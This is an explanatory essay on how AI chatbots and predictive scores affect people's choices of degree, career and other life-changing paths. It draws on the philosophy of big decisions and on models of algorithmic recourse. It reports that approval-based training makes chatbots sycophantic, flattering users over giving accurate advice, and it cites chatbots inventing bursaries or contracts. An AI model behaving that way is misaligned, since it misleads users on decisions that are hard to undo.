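# Meaningful choice and agency in AI-mediated consequential decisions

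## Consequential decisions and what it takes to choose one

A consequential decision strongly affects the course of a person's life and is hard to reverse. Examples include choosing a degree, marrying, emigrating, having a child and agreeing to a risky operation. People have long made such decisions with advice from others, and banks, universities and employers have long made decisions of this size about other people. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the advising and judging. This raises the questions of whether the resulting decisions are better or worse, and whether the people concerned are still choosing their futures in any meaningful sense. The second question is harder because answering it requires an account of what choosing a future involves.

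Suppose an eighteen-year-old student has offers to study law and fine art, and asks a chatbot which to accept. The chatbot asks about grades and interests, lists some advantages and disadvantages, and recommends law. This is an advisory setting, in which an AI system counsels a person who still decides and can ignore the advice. Now suppose the law school had earlier used a program to estimate every applicant's chance of finishing the course, and staff read only the files above a cut-off. This is a scoring setting, in which an institution's system scores or ranks people and the institution acts on the result. The student did not ask for the score and may never learn that it exists. A person can easily encounter both settings in a single career, but different things go wrong in each, so it helps to distinguish them.

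### Chatbots and scores

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit the text. At that stage it can continue a passage fluently but answers questions poorly, so developers train it further on people's approval. Often, they show people two answers to the same question and record which one each person prefers. They train a second model on those preferences to estimate how much people would like any new answer, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. Some developers also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users.

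This makes models far more useful, but the training rewards approval, which is only loosely connected to accuracy. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the training can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or useful challenge. If the student's message already leans towards law, the model may well reply with a good case for law. If that answer is wrong, the student won't find out for years, if ever, whereas someone given the wrong train time will find out soon.

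To produce a predictive score, an institution takes records of people whose outcomes it already knows, such as past students who did or did not graduate, and uses a statistical model to find which recorded features went with which outcome. For a new applicant, the model then returns a number, usually an estimated probability or a rank. The institution decides what to do with the number. It also decides what to predict, which is easier to overlook. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI can make a path seem chosen when it was not, and describes how need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score in such systems. A law school, for example, has no record of which students had the potential to be good lawyers. It does have first-year marks, so it predicts those, and the applicant's future comes to depend on how well marks reflect that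 potential.

### Small, medium and big decisions

Much of the philosophical vocabulary for such decisions comes from Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose paper *Big Decisions* (2006) has shaped most later discussion. Her earlier essay *Opting*, published in the 1984/85 yearbook of the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin, already contains the full scheme. Both begin with an analogy from physics. Newton's laws hold for middle-sized objects but fail for the very small and the very large, and she suggests that decision theory has similar limits.

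In standard decision theory, a person lists the options, estimates how likely each possible outcome is under each option, and assigns a number to how much each outcome is worth. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its likelihood, and the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility. Oxford University Press's blog post *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021) uses a week's grocery shopping to illustrate where this method works. This is a medium decision, in which tastes are stable, prices are roughly known, and the shopper can sensibly trade one thing off against another. Choosing among identical boxes of corn flakes is a small decision. The shopper merely picks one, because no reason favours any box over the others.

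"Small" here refers to the balance of reasons, not the stakes. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) recalls an example from Ullmann-Margalit's earlier work with Sidney Morgenbesser, in which two doors look the same and a treasure lies behind one of them. The stakes are high, but the person has no reason to prefer either door and can only pick one.

Big decisions threaten the recipe because they may change the tastes and beliefs that go into it. Ullmann-Margalit limits the class to personal decisions. She leaves out a judge passing sentence or a statesman going to war, since those decisions mainly affect other people. She also leaves out turning points that a person undergoes without choosing them, such as an accident or a stock market crash. When a law school's program turns the student away, the school's decision is not a big decision in her sense, because it mainly affects the student.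 For the student, the rejection is closer to an accident, because the student did not choose it. Scores bear on her account indirectly, by determining which futures the student can choose between.

### Opting, converting and drifting

She calls taking a big decision in the full sense "opting," and gives it four features. The decision is likely to transform the person, by which she means significantly change their beliefs and values. It is irrevocable, in that going back is impossible or prohibitively difficult. The person knows what kind of decision it is. Finally, the rejected option keeps what she calls a "shadow presence," meaning that the person still measures their life against it years later, whereas the options rejected in ordinary decisions stop mattering to them.

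The condition of awareness matters most, and it has two parts. The person must believe that they have a genuine choice between at least two viable alternatives, and that the choice is irrevocable and will change who they are. Her examples include King Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and someone gifted enough to face a clear choice early in life between becoming a concert pianist and becoming a mathematician. The student with two offers is in something like that position, though a degree is a borderline case. Many students can easily switch courses after a term, and for them the choice is not yet opting. It may be for a student who has borrowed heavily, or whose other offer will lapse for good.

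Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes opting, which requires believing that one has a genuine choice, from converting, in which a person knows that their life is about to change completely but has a strong sense that there is no other way. Converts also tend to see their former lives as wrong, whereas someone who opts may still respect the option they rejected. She suspects that Tolstoy was converting when he went to live as a peasant. Outsiders often cannot tell whether someone is converting. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler, for example, changed religion to remove obstacles to their careers, and she thinks such cases may have been ordinary decisions or even instances of opting.

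Ji uses the same word more strongly, for a person who is coerced into new values, while Ullmann-Margalit's convert only feels compelled. Her version seems more useful for thinking about AI, because a person could come away from months of conversation with a chatbot convinced that only one future is possible, although nobody had forced anything on them.

People drift when they lack the other belief. They know they are making decisions but do not see that any of them is big. A student might take a summer job in a solicitor's office because it pays, then a law module because the job was interesting, then a loan because the module went well, and be a lawyer by thirty. In support, Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described people becoming committed to a marriage or a career step by step, without ever making a definite decision about it. Janis and Mann also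 cited a study that found the same pattern in the careers of lawbreakers. Ullmann-Margalit thinks drifting can become self-deception when a well-informed observer would have seen the size of the commitment.

Ji says the distinction between opting and drifting concerns how a person enters a future, not how good that future turns out to be. Someone may drift into a satisfying life or opt for a painful one. A note in *Big Decisions* describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had predicted, and was happy. His earlier self would have denied that he opted rightly, but his later self said he had, and Ullmann-Margalit asks who is supposed to answer that question, and on whose behalf. So even a well-done survey of how satisfied graduates are with their degrees cannot show how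 many of them chose those degrees in her sense.

She also doesn't urge people to opt whenever they can. She considers it reasonable, where possible, to break a big decision into smaller, reversible ones, such as living together before marrying or teaching abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. In an interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the psychologist Shahar Hechtlinger calls this "testing the waters" and lists it among the strategies people use for decisions that may change them. It looks just like drifting from the outside, but people who test the waters take small steps because the decision is big, while drifters don't notice that it is.

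Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people find pure opting hard to face. They may avoid it by pretending that the decision is a series of ordinary ones, or by framing it in their own minds so that one option seems inevitable and opting feels like converting. She offers no evidence for this, and Hechtlinger says that researchers still know little about how people make such decisions. If she is right, people would welcome a confident recommendation from any source, for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

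### When the decision changes the person deciding

Decision theory can handle ordinary changes of mind, but Ullmann-Margalit argues that opting, her term for making a big decision, is different. In ordinary learning, new evidence shifts some beliefs, and the effect on the rest can be worked out from the old beliefs. In opting, the way a person assigns values and weighs evidence changes all at once, as when a drawing of a vase suddenly looks like two faces. She calls the beliefs and desires from which a person reasons their "rationality base". A person who opts must use their present base to choose between futures that each bring a new one, and cannot know in advance what the new one will be like. She concludes that no such choice can be rational in the sense of optimal, but leaves open whether it can be reasonable.

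By 2006 her position had hardened. Ben-Menahem quotes her as holding that people make their most fundamental choices "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons", because reasons always come from within some framework and so cannot justify it. Ben-Menahem thinks this treats a person's values too much like the axioms of a geometry. People do criticise their deepest commitments, usually after seeing where those commitments have led. Ben-Menahem's examples are disillusioned communists and people who gave up on kibbutz life. This is a good reply, but it describes people who have lived by their values and seen the results, and the student has not lived as either a lawyer or an artist.

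The philosopher L. A. Paul starts from that gap in *Transformative Experience* (2014), which made the subject widely known. Marcus Arvan's entry in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) sets out the central distinction. An experience is epistemically transformative if it gives a person knowledge that only the experience can give, as seeing colour for the first time would for someone raised in a black-and-white room. It is personally transformative if it changes the person's core preferences or values. Paul argues that having a first child is both. Parents often come to value their child above everything else, and no amount of babysitting shows a person what that will be like.

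Paul disagrees with Ullmann-Margalit about what follows. She accepts that statistics about other people can make such a choice rational, since it is evidence if nearly everyone who made the choice is glad they did. But she doubts that the choice can also be authentic, meaning that it reflects the chooser's own understanding of what the outcome would be like. She suggests choosing in order to discover who one will become. Critics reply that this only moves the problem, since a person might become someone who wishes they had never found out. Others question the premise, arguing that stories, testimony and similar experiences give people partial knowledge, which is often enough. This seems right for choosing a degree. The student can spend a summer in a studio and talk to painters in their fifties, and will know more afterwards, though not everything.

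The philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) gives this gradual learning a larger role. Ji draws on her account of aspiration, in which a person works towards a value they do not yet fully understand. A student may sign up for life drawing with only a vague sense that it might be worthwhile, partly because a friend goes. They learn what is worth caring about by drawing, badly at first. Their reasons improve as they continue, and the process is unlike a single leap between two known options. A question such as "which degree fits my goals?" can therefore be premature, because the person is still working out their goals.

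The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai argued in 2004 that the "capacity to aspire" is unequally distributed. In Ji's account of the argument, people learn to imagine and pursue futures with the help of institutions, stories, role models, recognition from others and opportunities to experiment, and some people have far more of these than others. A student whose aunt paints for a living knows what the bad years look like and whom to ask for help, while another student with the same talent and the same two offers may see only one real option. Hechtlinger makes the related point that history and circumstance affect what people can choose. Becoming a parent is now a choice for many people in Western societies, but for many others it has never been one. Opting requires believing that there are two viable alternatives, and whether a person can believe that depends a good deal on where they grew up.

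### Law or art

For example, suppose the student today rates a successful life in law at 7, a successful life in art at 4, and failure in either at 0. Suppose also that if the student goes to art school and becomes an artist, they will then rate art at 9 and law at 2. Law is better by 3 points on the student's current ratings, but art is better by 7 on the ratings they would have as an artist.

If an AI system that forecasts success with perfect accuracy predicted that the student would succeed in either law or art, the two selves would still disagree. Today's self would still rate law 7 and art 4, and the artist would still rate law 2 and art 9. Less favorable forecasts mostly leave the disagreement in place too. If the chance of success is 80% in law and 40% in art, multiplying each rating by the chance of success gives today's self 5.6 for law and 1.6 for art, and the artist 1.6 for law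 and 3.6 for art.

A sufficiently lopsided forecast does settle the choice. If the chance of success is 80% in law and 10% in art, even the artist's ratings favour law, by 1.6 to 0.9. Today's ratings favour art only if the chance of success in art is more than 1.75 times the chance in law (7 divided by 4), while the artist's ratings favour art if it is more than about 0.22 times the chance in law (2 divided by 9). Between those ratios, the two sets of ratings favour different options, so even an exactly right forecast leaves open whose ratings should count. Most real applicants with two good offers would presumably fall in this range.

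The most developed reply from decision theory is that all of them count a little. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) compares a person to a corporation of past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. On his view, the value of an option is a weighted average of the ratings these selves give to the life it leads to. Each future self rates only the life it would be living. If the student becomes a lawyer, there is no artist, so the calculation leaves out the artist's 2 for law and uses the future lawyer's rating instead.

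Suppose we ignore past selves and give the future self a weight *w* between 0 and 1, with the rest going to the present self. If the lawyer would still rate law at 7, law is worth 7 whatever the weight. Art is worth 4(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 4 + 5*w*, which exceeds 7 when *w* is greater than 3/5, so a student who gives the future artist more weight than that should go to art school. But if the lawyer would also grow into the job and come to rate law at 9, law is worth 7 + 2*w*. Art is then never worth more than law, provided both future selves get the same weight.

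Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Today she would rate a life in the police at 2 and one in conservation at 6. But police work tends to make people value conformity more, and Pettigrew cites research suggesting that the training causes the change. If she became a police officer, she would rate that life at 18, while as a conservation officer she would still rate hers at 6. With these numbers, she should join the police if she gives her future self's ratings a weight above 1/4.

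The choice now depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew argues against equal weights, because they would often require people to reshape their values to fit whatever world they live in, even an oppressive one. He gives more weight to selves that share the present self's memories and beliefs, to selves whose sacrifices have benefited it, and to selves whose values are close to its own. The artist has reversed the student's ranking of the two careers, so by that last standard the artist should probably get less weight than a self whose values are closer to the student's. The drawback, according to a post on the Oxford University Press blog, is that someone who always discounts selves with distant values will never choose to become very different, and will stay "stuck in a small circle" of current values even when the other values are perfectly good.

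Another worry is technical. The same preferences can be written on different utility scales, just as the same temperatures can. Halving the artist's numbers and adding 1 turns 9 and 2 into 5.5 and 2. The artist's preferences have not changed, but art is now worth at most 5.5 to the student and can never beat 7. The method therefore needs one scale for all of a person's selves. Pettigrew thinks this is possible and spends a chapter explaining how, but the International Encyclopedia of Ethics reports an objection by Isaacs (2019) that the averaging is mathematically ill defined when the utility functions differ.

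Pettigrew shows that the student can't settle the decision by asking which choice they will be glad to have made. The future artist will be glad to have chosen art, and the future lawyer may be just as glad to have chosen law, so this test can favor both options. It also ignores what the student cares about now. A forecasting system that learned from thousands of graduates might one day estimate the artist's 9 quite well, and on Pettigrew's approach that would be useful evidence, but it would not determine how much weight the 9 should get. Paul objected that an earlier version of his approach, from 2015, alienates people from their own decisions by resting them mainly on third-person data about others. The same objection would apply to a student who accepted the forecast of 9 on trust.

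## The argument that AI can make a path seem chosen when it was not

Ji argues that a student who enrols because of a forecast taken on trust may have chosen very little, even though they appear to have chosen a career. Ji calls this the "illusion of opting", in which a person appears to make a meaningful choice of a future while their ability to choose it weakens. Ji's term for that ability, "meta-capacity", builds on Appadurai's work on aspiration. It means the ability to form, test, question and revise aims, which people have largely because other people and institutions support it. A student needs meta-capacity to work out whether to want a place at law school, and to notice after a term that the answer has changed, whereas getting in takes ordinary abilities.

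### The argument in steps

Ji makes the argument in continuous prose. As numbered steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Some decisions change the people who take them and are hard to undo, so nobody can fully judge the resulting future before living it.
2. Choosing such a future in a meaningful way requires meta-capacity.
3. AI scores and recommendations make such a future look like an ordinary risk.
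4. AI systems also turn half-formed wishes into plans before the person has had a chance to test them.
5. People who follow these plans tend to convert or drift, while appearing to opt.
6. As this spreads, AI displaces the people and institutions that help others test their aims, and so weakens meta-capacity.

The argument's conclusion is that AI can make it seem that people chose a future while weakening their ability to choose it, even if its output is accurate, fair and explained.

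The first two premises come from the philosophers of big decisions and aspiration. The third comes from Ji, who worries that a confident figure makes the whole future look settled, including the part that the figure doesn't cover. Suppose a program gives the student an 80% chance of success in law. That is useful to know, but it leaves open whose ratings of the two careers should count. Better statistics would not remove the worry, because even if the program reported 80%, give or take five points, the student might still think that the only open question was whether they would succeed.

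Ji calls the process in the fourth premise "algorithmic compression". Aspirations usually begin as a muddle of attraction, anxiety, imitation and social pressure, which takes time to sort out. A chatbot can let someone skip that sorting. A student who types that law might be interesting can have a reading list, a draft personal statement and a calendar of deadlines within a minute. These are helpful, but they also make law a little harder to drop. A sycophantic chatbot will praise the plan as well.

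Chatbot design may add to the effect. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that chatbots give users an illusion of control. Users can ask almost anything and regenerate any answer they dislike. But a chatbot usually gives one answer where a search engine would list sources, and users cannot see which views it left out. Chatbots also often end by offering next steps, which makes it less obvious that the user could dispute the previous one. If a chatbot offers either to draft the personal statement or to compare law modules, both options assume that the student will go to law school. Ghosh and colleagues argue from other people's research, so they do more to explain how the fourth premise could be true than to establish that it is.

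### Converting without coercion

The fifth premise borrows Ullmann-Margalit's vocabulary, but Ji's convert is coerced, while hers only feels compelled. Her 1984/85 essay gives Tolstoy and the Apostles as likely converts, and St Paul as the most dramatic example. The notes to *Big Decisions* add people who converted to or from communism, citing the memoirs of Whittaker Chambers and Arthur Koestler. They also quote William James, who thought that love, ambition or revenge could bring about the same kind of change. None of these examples involves one person forcing another. In her account, the compulsion comes from causes and motives within the person, which play the role that reasons play in opting. Someone baptised at sword-point is almost the opposite of such a convert, since they may well keep their old values and know exactly who took the choice away.

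So the coerced reading doesn't fit her text. Ji doesn't need that reading, though, because Ji describes conversion through AI as happening without force, when a person takes a future shaped by the system as their own before they have had enough room to test it.

A more awkward problem is that neither Ullmann-Margalit's convert nor her drifter thinks they are opting. The convert does not believe they have a choice, and the drifter does not believe anything big is at stake. If chatbots make people convert or drift, it is unclear who is supposed to be under the illusion of opting.

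The path could seem chosen to onlookers, since the admissions office sees a signed form and the parents see a decision, and Ji does write of the "outward marks" of opting. It could also seem chosen to the person, looking back years later on how they came to study law. But the description seems to best fit a student who believes that the choice is momentous and, wrongly, that both paths are open. Perhaps the chatbot described a place at art school that no longer exists. Or perhaps the place exists, but after months of encouragement towards law the student could no longer have taken it seriously. This student holds both of the beliefs that opting requires, so Ullmann-Margalit might well say that they opted. Ji would disagree, because Ji also requires that the person be able to revise their relation to the future on offer and contest the terms in which it appears. This standard is stricter than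 Ullmann-Margalit's, and readers who accept her account of big decisions need not accept Ji's additional requirements.

### Four familiar harms

Ji distinguishes the illusion of opting from four harms that researchers already study. The first is false content, which means untrue or unsupported statements by an AI system, often called hallucinations. For example, a chatbot might tell the student about a bursary that doesn't exist.

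Manipulation influences people by bypassing their reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) emphasises that manipulation is hidden, and gives the example of a fitness app. When a user walks less than usual, the app shows a graph of the decline beside a list of ten healthy work habits, one of which is a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. The graph may be accurate, so manipulation does not require a lie. Susser thinks manipulation damages autonomy because people act for reasons they don't understand and therefore can't endorse.

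A system is opaque when an affected person cannot learn how or why it reached its output. The person lacks recourse when they have no real way to get an unfavourable decision changed, whether by acting differently or by challenging it. These two problems often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A law school could publish its scoring formula but refuse all appeals, or hear appeals without ever explaining the formula.

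According to Ji, any of the four can become a failure of life-direction, meaning that it leads a person into a future that only seems to be their choice. A student who discovers the next day that the bursary was invented loses an afternoon, but one who turns down the other offer because of it may change the course of their life. Ji's opening example also involves false content of this kind: a chatbot promised a security guard a publishing contract. An unexplained rejection can have a similar effect if the applicant concludes that people like them don't become lawyers and eventually comes to see some other career as the one they wanted.

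Ji argues that existing research usually starts too late. Computer scientists who study recourse, for example, look for changes that would turn a rejection into an acceptance. Their work helps an applicant who wants to get into law school, but they take for granted that the applicant should keep trying. Researchers who study AI assistants tend to assume that users already have a goal or a life plan. Those who study human oversight mostly examine whether the judge or recruiter who reads a score is still thinking for themselves, and pay less attention to the person being scored.

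### Is there a fifth harm?

A sceptic can reply that falsehoods, manipulation, opacity and blocked appeals already account for all of the harm. Ji's wording leaves room for this objection, because the claim that familiar failures can become failures of life-direction sounds like a description of the same four harms when the stakes are high. If the illusion is distinct from these harms, it should be possible to find one of them without the illusion, and the illusion without any of them.

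The first is easy to find, even in a consequential decision. Suppose the student spends the summer in a studio, argues about the choice with an aunt who paints and a cousin who is a solicitor, and chooses art knowing that the law offer will lapse for good. The chatbot had wrongly stated that the fees cover materials, and the student ends up £1,500 short. The false information caused real harm, but the student still opted. Or suppose a law school rejects an applicant on a secret score and allows no appeal. An applicant with two other offers can opt between them. An applicant with only one other offer cannot opt, but knows this.

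Suppose another student tells a chatbot in January that they want to be a lawyer, because a teacher once said they argue well. The chatbot gives correct figures with sources. At the top of every answer, it states that it is ranking courses by graduate salary, as the student asked, and that a different measure would give a different order. It recommends a university that publishes its admissions formula and hears appeals. By June the student has a place, but nobody, including the student, has asked whether they would like a lawyer's daily work.

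The advice was true, open and explained, and the student could have appealed against a rejection. They still drifted into law, and would say they had chosen it.

It seems better to admit that something went wrong here that the four harms do not cover than to call it manipulation. The sceptic might argue that the influence became hidden, since Susser points out that people stop noticing technologies once they are used to them, and by March the student may no longer be reading the line about salaries. But if manipulation includes every influence that people have stopped noticing, it also includes the teacher's remark, and the word is no longer much use for telling good influences from bad ones.

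The example is plausible. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on a long European holiday who would not go to the opera with their friends because it involved too few steps, and who cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed that they had missed the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than these outings. Value capture happens when a person's values are rich and subtle, or are becoming so, and a simplified version from their surroundings, usually a number, comes to dominate their reasoning. The paper's other examples include grade averages and ranked lists of schools. The step count may have been accurate, the couple could see it at any time, and they were free to take the devices off.

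Ji can therefore use the salary example to identify a conceptually distinct harm, but not to show that the chatbot caused it. The student had already fixed on the aim before using the chatbot, and might have got to law school just as thoughtlessly with an efficient careers officer's help.

### Teachers, families and markets

This leads to a second objection, that AI is not special here. Children become doctors because their parents are doctors, and teenagers choose degrees from league tables. This sort of influence did not trouble Ullmann-Margalit, who mentions in a note to *Big Decisions* that institutions could design incentives to encourage people to become legal service lawyers instead of corporate ones.

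Ji concedes that outside influence is unavoidable and that aspirations depend on it, but argues that AI differs by compressing that influence. A teacher, an aunt and a newspaper article influence a student over several years and tend to contradict one another, so the student has to weigh them. A chatbot can combine everything into one coherent plan in an evening. Chatbots may also vary less than human advisers do. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models from several families, asked for a metaphor about time, all gave one of the same two answers.

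This reply is reasonable, but it makes the difference one of degree. Some parents compress a child's future more thoroughly than any chatbot, and they can withdraw money and affection if the child resists. People can also ask a chatbot to argue the other side, which not all parents will do. So the argument must be that AI leaves people less room to test their aims than whatever it replaces, and for many people what it replaces may not be very good. Ullmann-Margalit had heard of evidence that people are more careless about big decisions than ordinary ones, though she did not know how conclusive it was. She had also met people who thought a life-determining decision should be made by instinct. If most people never examined their aims very closely, they lose little by using a chatbot that doesn't prompt them to.

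### People with few advisers

Ji thinks the illusion of choice most harms people who have few advisers and little margin for error. A student with a painter in the family, a good careers office and some savings can treat a chatbot's recommendation as one opinion among several. A student without these advantages may have no other advice. If the path turns out badly, the first student loses a year, while the second may lose any savings they have, their eligibility for another loan and the confidence to try again.

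It is hard to dispute that mistakes do more harm to people with less to fall back on, and this is true of bad advice from any source. Whether these people are also more exposed to the illusion of having chosen depends on what they would have had without the chatbot.

The opposite view, that AI can make a real choice possible, is attractive because many people have little other guidance. A student with no painter in the family has the most to gain from a chatbot that can explain, at any hour and for little or no money, how artists earn a living and which courses have bursaries. If the student has only ever seen one viable path, hearing about a second may be what allows them to choose.

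Ji answers that the illusion can arise "amid abundant options", so a longer list doesn't help a person who can't test the options on it. That is true but incomplete, because a student has to learn that art school is a possibility before spending a summer in a studio, and a chatbot can teach them that. A chatbot could easily have both effects on the same person. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the chatbot sends the student to talk to painters or keeps them talking to it. Ji seems to agree, since the paper's proposals include referring users to human and community support.

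The claim about disadvantage is the least secure part of the argument, though it may be the most important. Someone could test it by comparing chatbot users who have few advisers with similar students who don't use a chatbot, but not by comparing them with students who have good counsellors.

### Delegating the decision

Some people would rather not decide. The best account of why this can be reasonable comes from Ullmann-Margalit and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their working paper *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998), which appeared in the journal *Ethics* the following year, describes strategies that people adopt in advance to avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier, such as following a rule, taking small steps, tossing a coin or handing the decision to somebody else. On this account, rational people weigh the harm from mistakes together with the burden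 of deciding, which includes time, anxiety and anticipated regret, and try to keep the total low. Delegation makes sense when the decision is a heavy burden for the person and a suitable delegate would make fewer mistakes. People may also want to avoid responsibility for a decision that they would have got right.

A student who knows that they panic about the future might ask a chatbot to choose between law and art, and resolve to follow its answer. They seem to have exercised their freedom in deciding how to decide, much as they would by leaving the choice to an aunt. If so, the chatbot's later choice of law is indirectly theirs, and nobody is under an illusion about it.

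The objection has little force in the scoring setting because the law school, not the applicant, delegated the decision about the applicant to the program. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit themselves treat delegation without consent as a form of paternalism.

When AI acts as an adviser, the argument depends on whether people know they are delegating. Nguyen excludes from value capture cases in which people use an outside measure "under full reflective control", meaning that they select, monitor and adapt it in light of their own richer values. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit similarly argue that a person can keep control over any delegate by treating it as a mere adviser or by keeping the power to take the decision back.

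There is some evidence that people have this kind of control in mind. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI system should carry out and where authority over consequential decisions should remain. Those judgements were about how things should be arranged, whereas Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied what people do. Their paper, *LLMs as Oracles*, examined oracle use, which means asking a model to supply the judgement or decision on a subjective personal question instead of help in reaching one. The 52 people who donated their chat histories under-reported how often they did this, and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis. A habit is hard to call deliberate delegation if the person doesn't know how much of it they do. However, people also misjudge many habits that they chose freely, and labelling someone's questions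 as oracle use may itself encourage them to regret asking.

A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a mistake. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit define errors as suboptimal outcomes, "whatever the criteria for deciding optimality". The criteria for a tax return are known, but the student choosing between law and art has yet to settle them. No delegate, including the aunt, can therefore have a record of getting such decisions right in the usual sense. A student who delegates the decision also delegates the choice of whose ratings to use, which may be much more than they meant to hand over. Sunstein makes a related point in *Choosing Not to Choose*, that learning and developing one's own preferences and values can be reasons to choose actively even when delegation is available.

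In *Deciding to Opt* (2023), however, Sunstein proposes a way to settle the criteria. Since preferences change with the decision, people should set them aside and ask which option would make their lives better, taking account of pleasure, purpose and the richness of their experience. If that is right, a delegate could be reliable after all, provided it knew enough about what makes lives go well, and a person whom a chatbot steered into a better life would have lost rather little. Ji would disagree, because Ji thinks the way a person enters a future matters apart from how good that future turns out to be. Experiments can't resolve this disagreement, which is about whether choosing one's life has value of its own or only tends to produce better lives. People who otherwise agree about chatbots may differ on it. To use Sunstein's proposal, the student would also need a view about what welfare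 is, which Sunstein grants might be a hard question.

Handing a decision to chance can help a person choose. A note in *Big Decisions* quotes a poem by Piet Hein that recommends spinning a penny, because while it is in the air people suddenly know what they are hoping for. Cheng and colleagues cite studies showing that people's feelings about how a coin lands reflect what they already preferred. They think the old oracles worked in much the same way, since visitors had to interpret an ambiguous answer for themselves. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, is specific and confident, and it may lean towards whatever the user seemed to want. A student could still use a chatbot like a coin by asking for a verdict and noticing whether they feel relieved or disappointed.

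### What could count against the premises

The first two premises are mostly philosophical, although the first would be doubtful if research showed that careers, marriages and children rarely change what people value. The other four are empirical, and Ji supports them with argument and examples.

If the third premise is right, a score makes people less curious about the things it doesn't measure. Researchers could test this by giving some students a probability of success in each career, giving others the same facts without the number, and recording what each group still wants to find out. If the students with the number asked as many questions about what the work is like as the students without it, the premise would look wrong, at least for that kind of forecast.

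Some evidence already counts against part of the fourth. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support human agency, includes prompts in which a user asks the model to make an important life decision and promises to act on the answer. In initial testing, models consistently declined to decide, so the designers made the test harder by adding arguments for why the model should, such as the user's stress. This suggests that models of that period did not generally make decisions for users who openly asked them to. But the test covers a single exchange, and a student who asks for help with a personal statement hasn't asked the model to decide anything. Cheng and colleagues cite other research in which models rarely asked clarifying questions and tended to fill in whatever an underspecified question left out. That is closer to what Ji means by compression, and a model could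 do it even if it declines to make life decisions for users.

The fifth premise needs evidence that people's values or commitments shift without their noticing how far. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards a personal focus. This is far from a lasting change in values, but it could have lasting consequences if the person signs a contract or resigns from a job during the shift. To detect drift, researchers would have to follow people for months and ask whether they could identify the point at which they became committed. They would also need a comparison group that didn't use chatbots, because people can drift into careers and marriages without them, as Janis and Mann described in the 1970s.

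The sixth premise is the hardest to test because it concerns how an ability changes over years, perhaps across a whole society. Ji's argument would be weaker if regular chatbot users came to consider more alternatives than similar non-users, consult more people before committing themselves, and change course sooner when a path didn't suit them. It would be stronger if they came to do these things less than non-users while feeling surer that their choices were their own.

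## Mathematical models of opaque scores, recourse and lost options

A mathematical model can show whether AI could weaken people's ability to choose a future and what would have to be true for that to happen, but it cannot establish that it is happening. Most existing models address a narrower question, which is whether people can do anything when an institution refuses them because of a score.

### Finding out why

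A person who wants to change a refusal usually needs to know what caused it. Jenna Burrell's paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why this can be difficult. First, a lender may keep its formula secret from competitors, or from applicants who might game it. Second, most applicants lack the technical knowledge to read the program even if the lender published it. Third, a complex model that has learned from millions of records may combine thousands of features in ways that do not match human reasoning, so even its engineers may be unable to say why one applicant scored below another.

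These problems need different remedies. A regulator can order a lender to disclose its formula, and a knowledgeable friend can explain it to the applicant, but neither helps much if nobody can understand the model.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling applicants what would have had to be different for the lender to say yes. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. The lender can work this out by trying altered applications on the model, without revealing or even understanding how the model works. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though Wachter and colleagues think several different explanations will often be more useful than one.

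The applicant learns from such an explanation that another £15,000 of income would have been enough, but not whether the lender also counted an old default, or recorded it wrongly. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people contest decisions as well as adapt to them, but one sentence about income may not help much in contesting a decision.

### The cheapest way to an approval

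An applicant may know exactly what would have changed the decision and still be unable to do it. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore wrote recourse as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the list of a person's features, *a* a list of changes to them, and *f* the lender's rule, which gives +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The problem is then:

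minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

*A*(*x*) is the set of changes that the person could actually make. It excludes becoming younger, for example, or owning half a credit card. The solution to the problem is the easiest change that wins approval. If there is no solution, the person has no recourse. This method can prove that no such change exists, whereas many other methods of generating explanations only fail to find one, which leaves open whether one exists.

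Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 8:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands of pounds) + years in current job − 3 × past defaults

An applicant earning £30,000, with two years in the job and one default, scores 6 + 2 − 3 = 5. Each extra £10,000 adds 2 points, so a rise of £15,000 appears to be enough to reach 8. The applicant could also reach 8 by staying in the job for three more years on the same pay, or by staying one more year and earning £10,000 more.

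The lender's formula does not show which change would be easiest for the applicant. Somebody has to supply a cost function that estimates how hard each change is, and the advice depends heavily on it. Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring a change by how far it moves the person within the population's distribution for that feature. This puts income and years in a job on a common scale, but it does not account for an applicant's own circumstances, such as a sick parent to look after or a boss who never gives raises.

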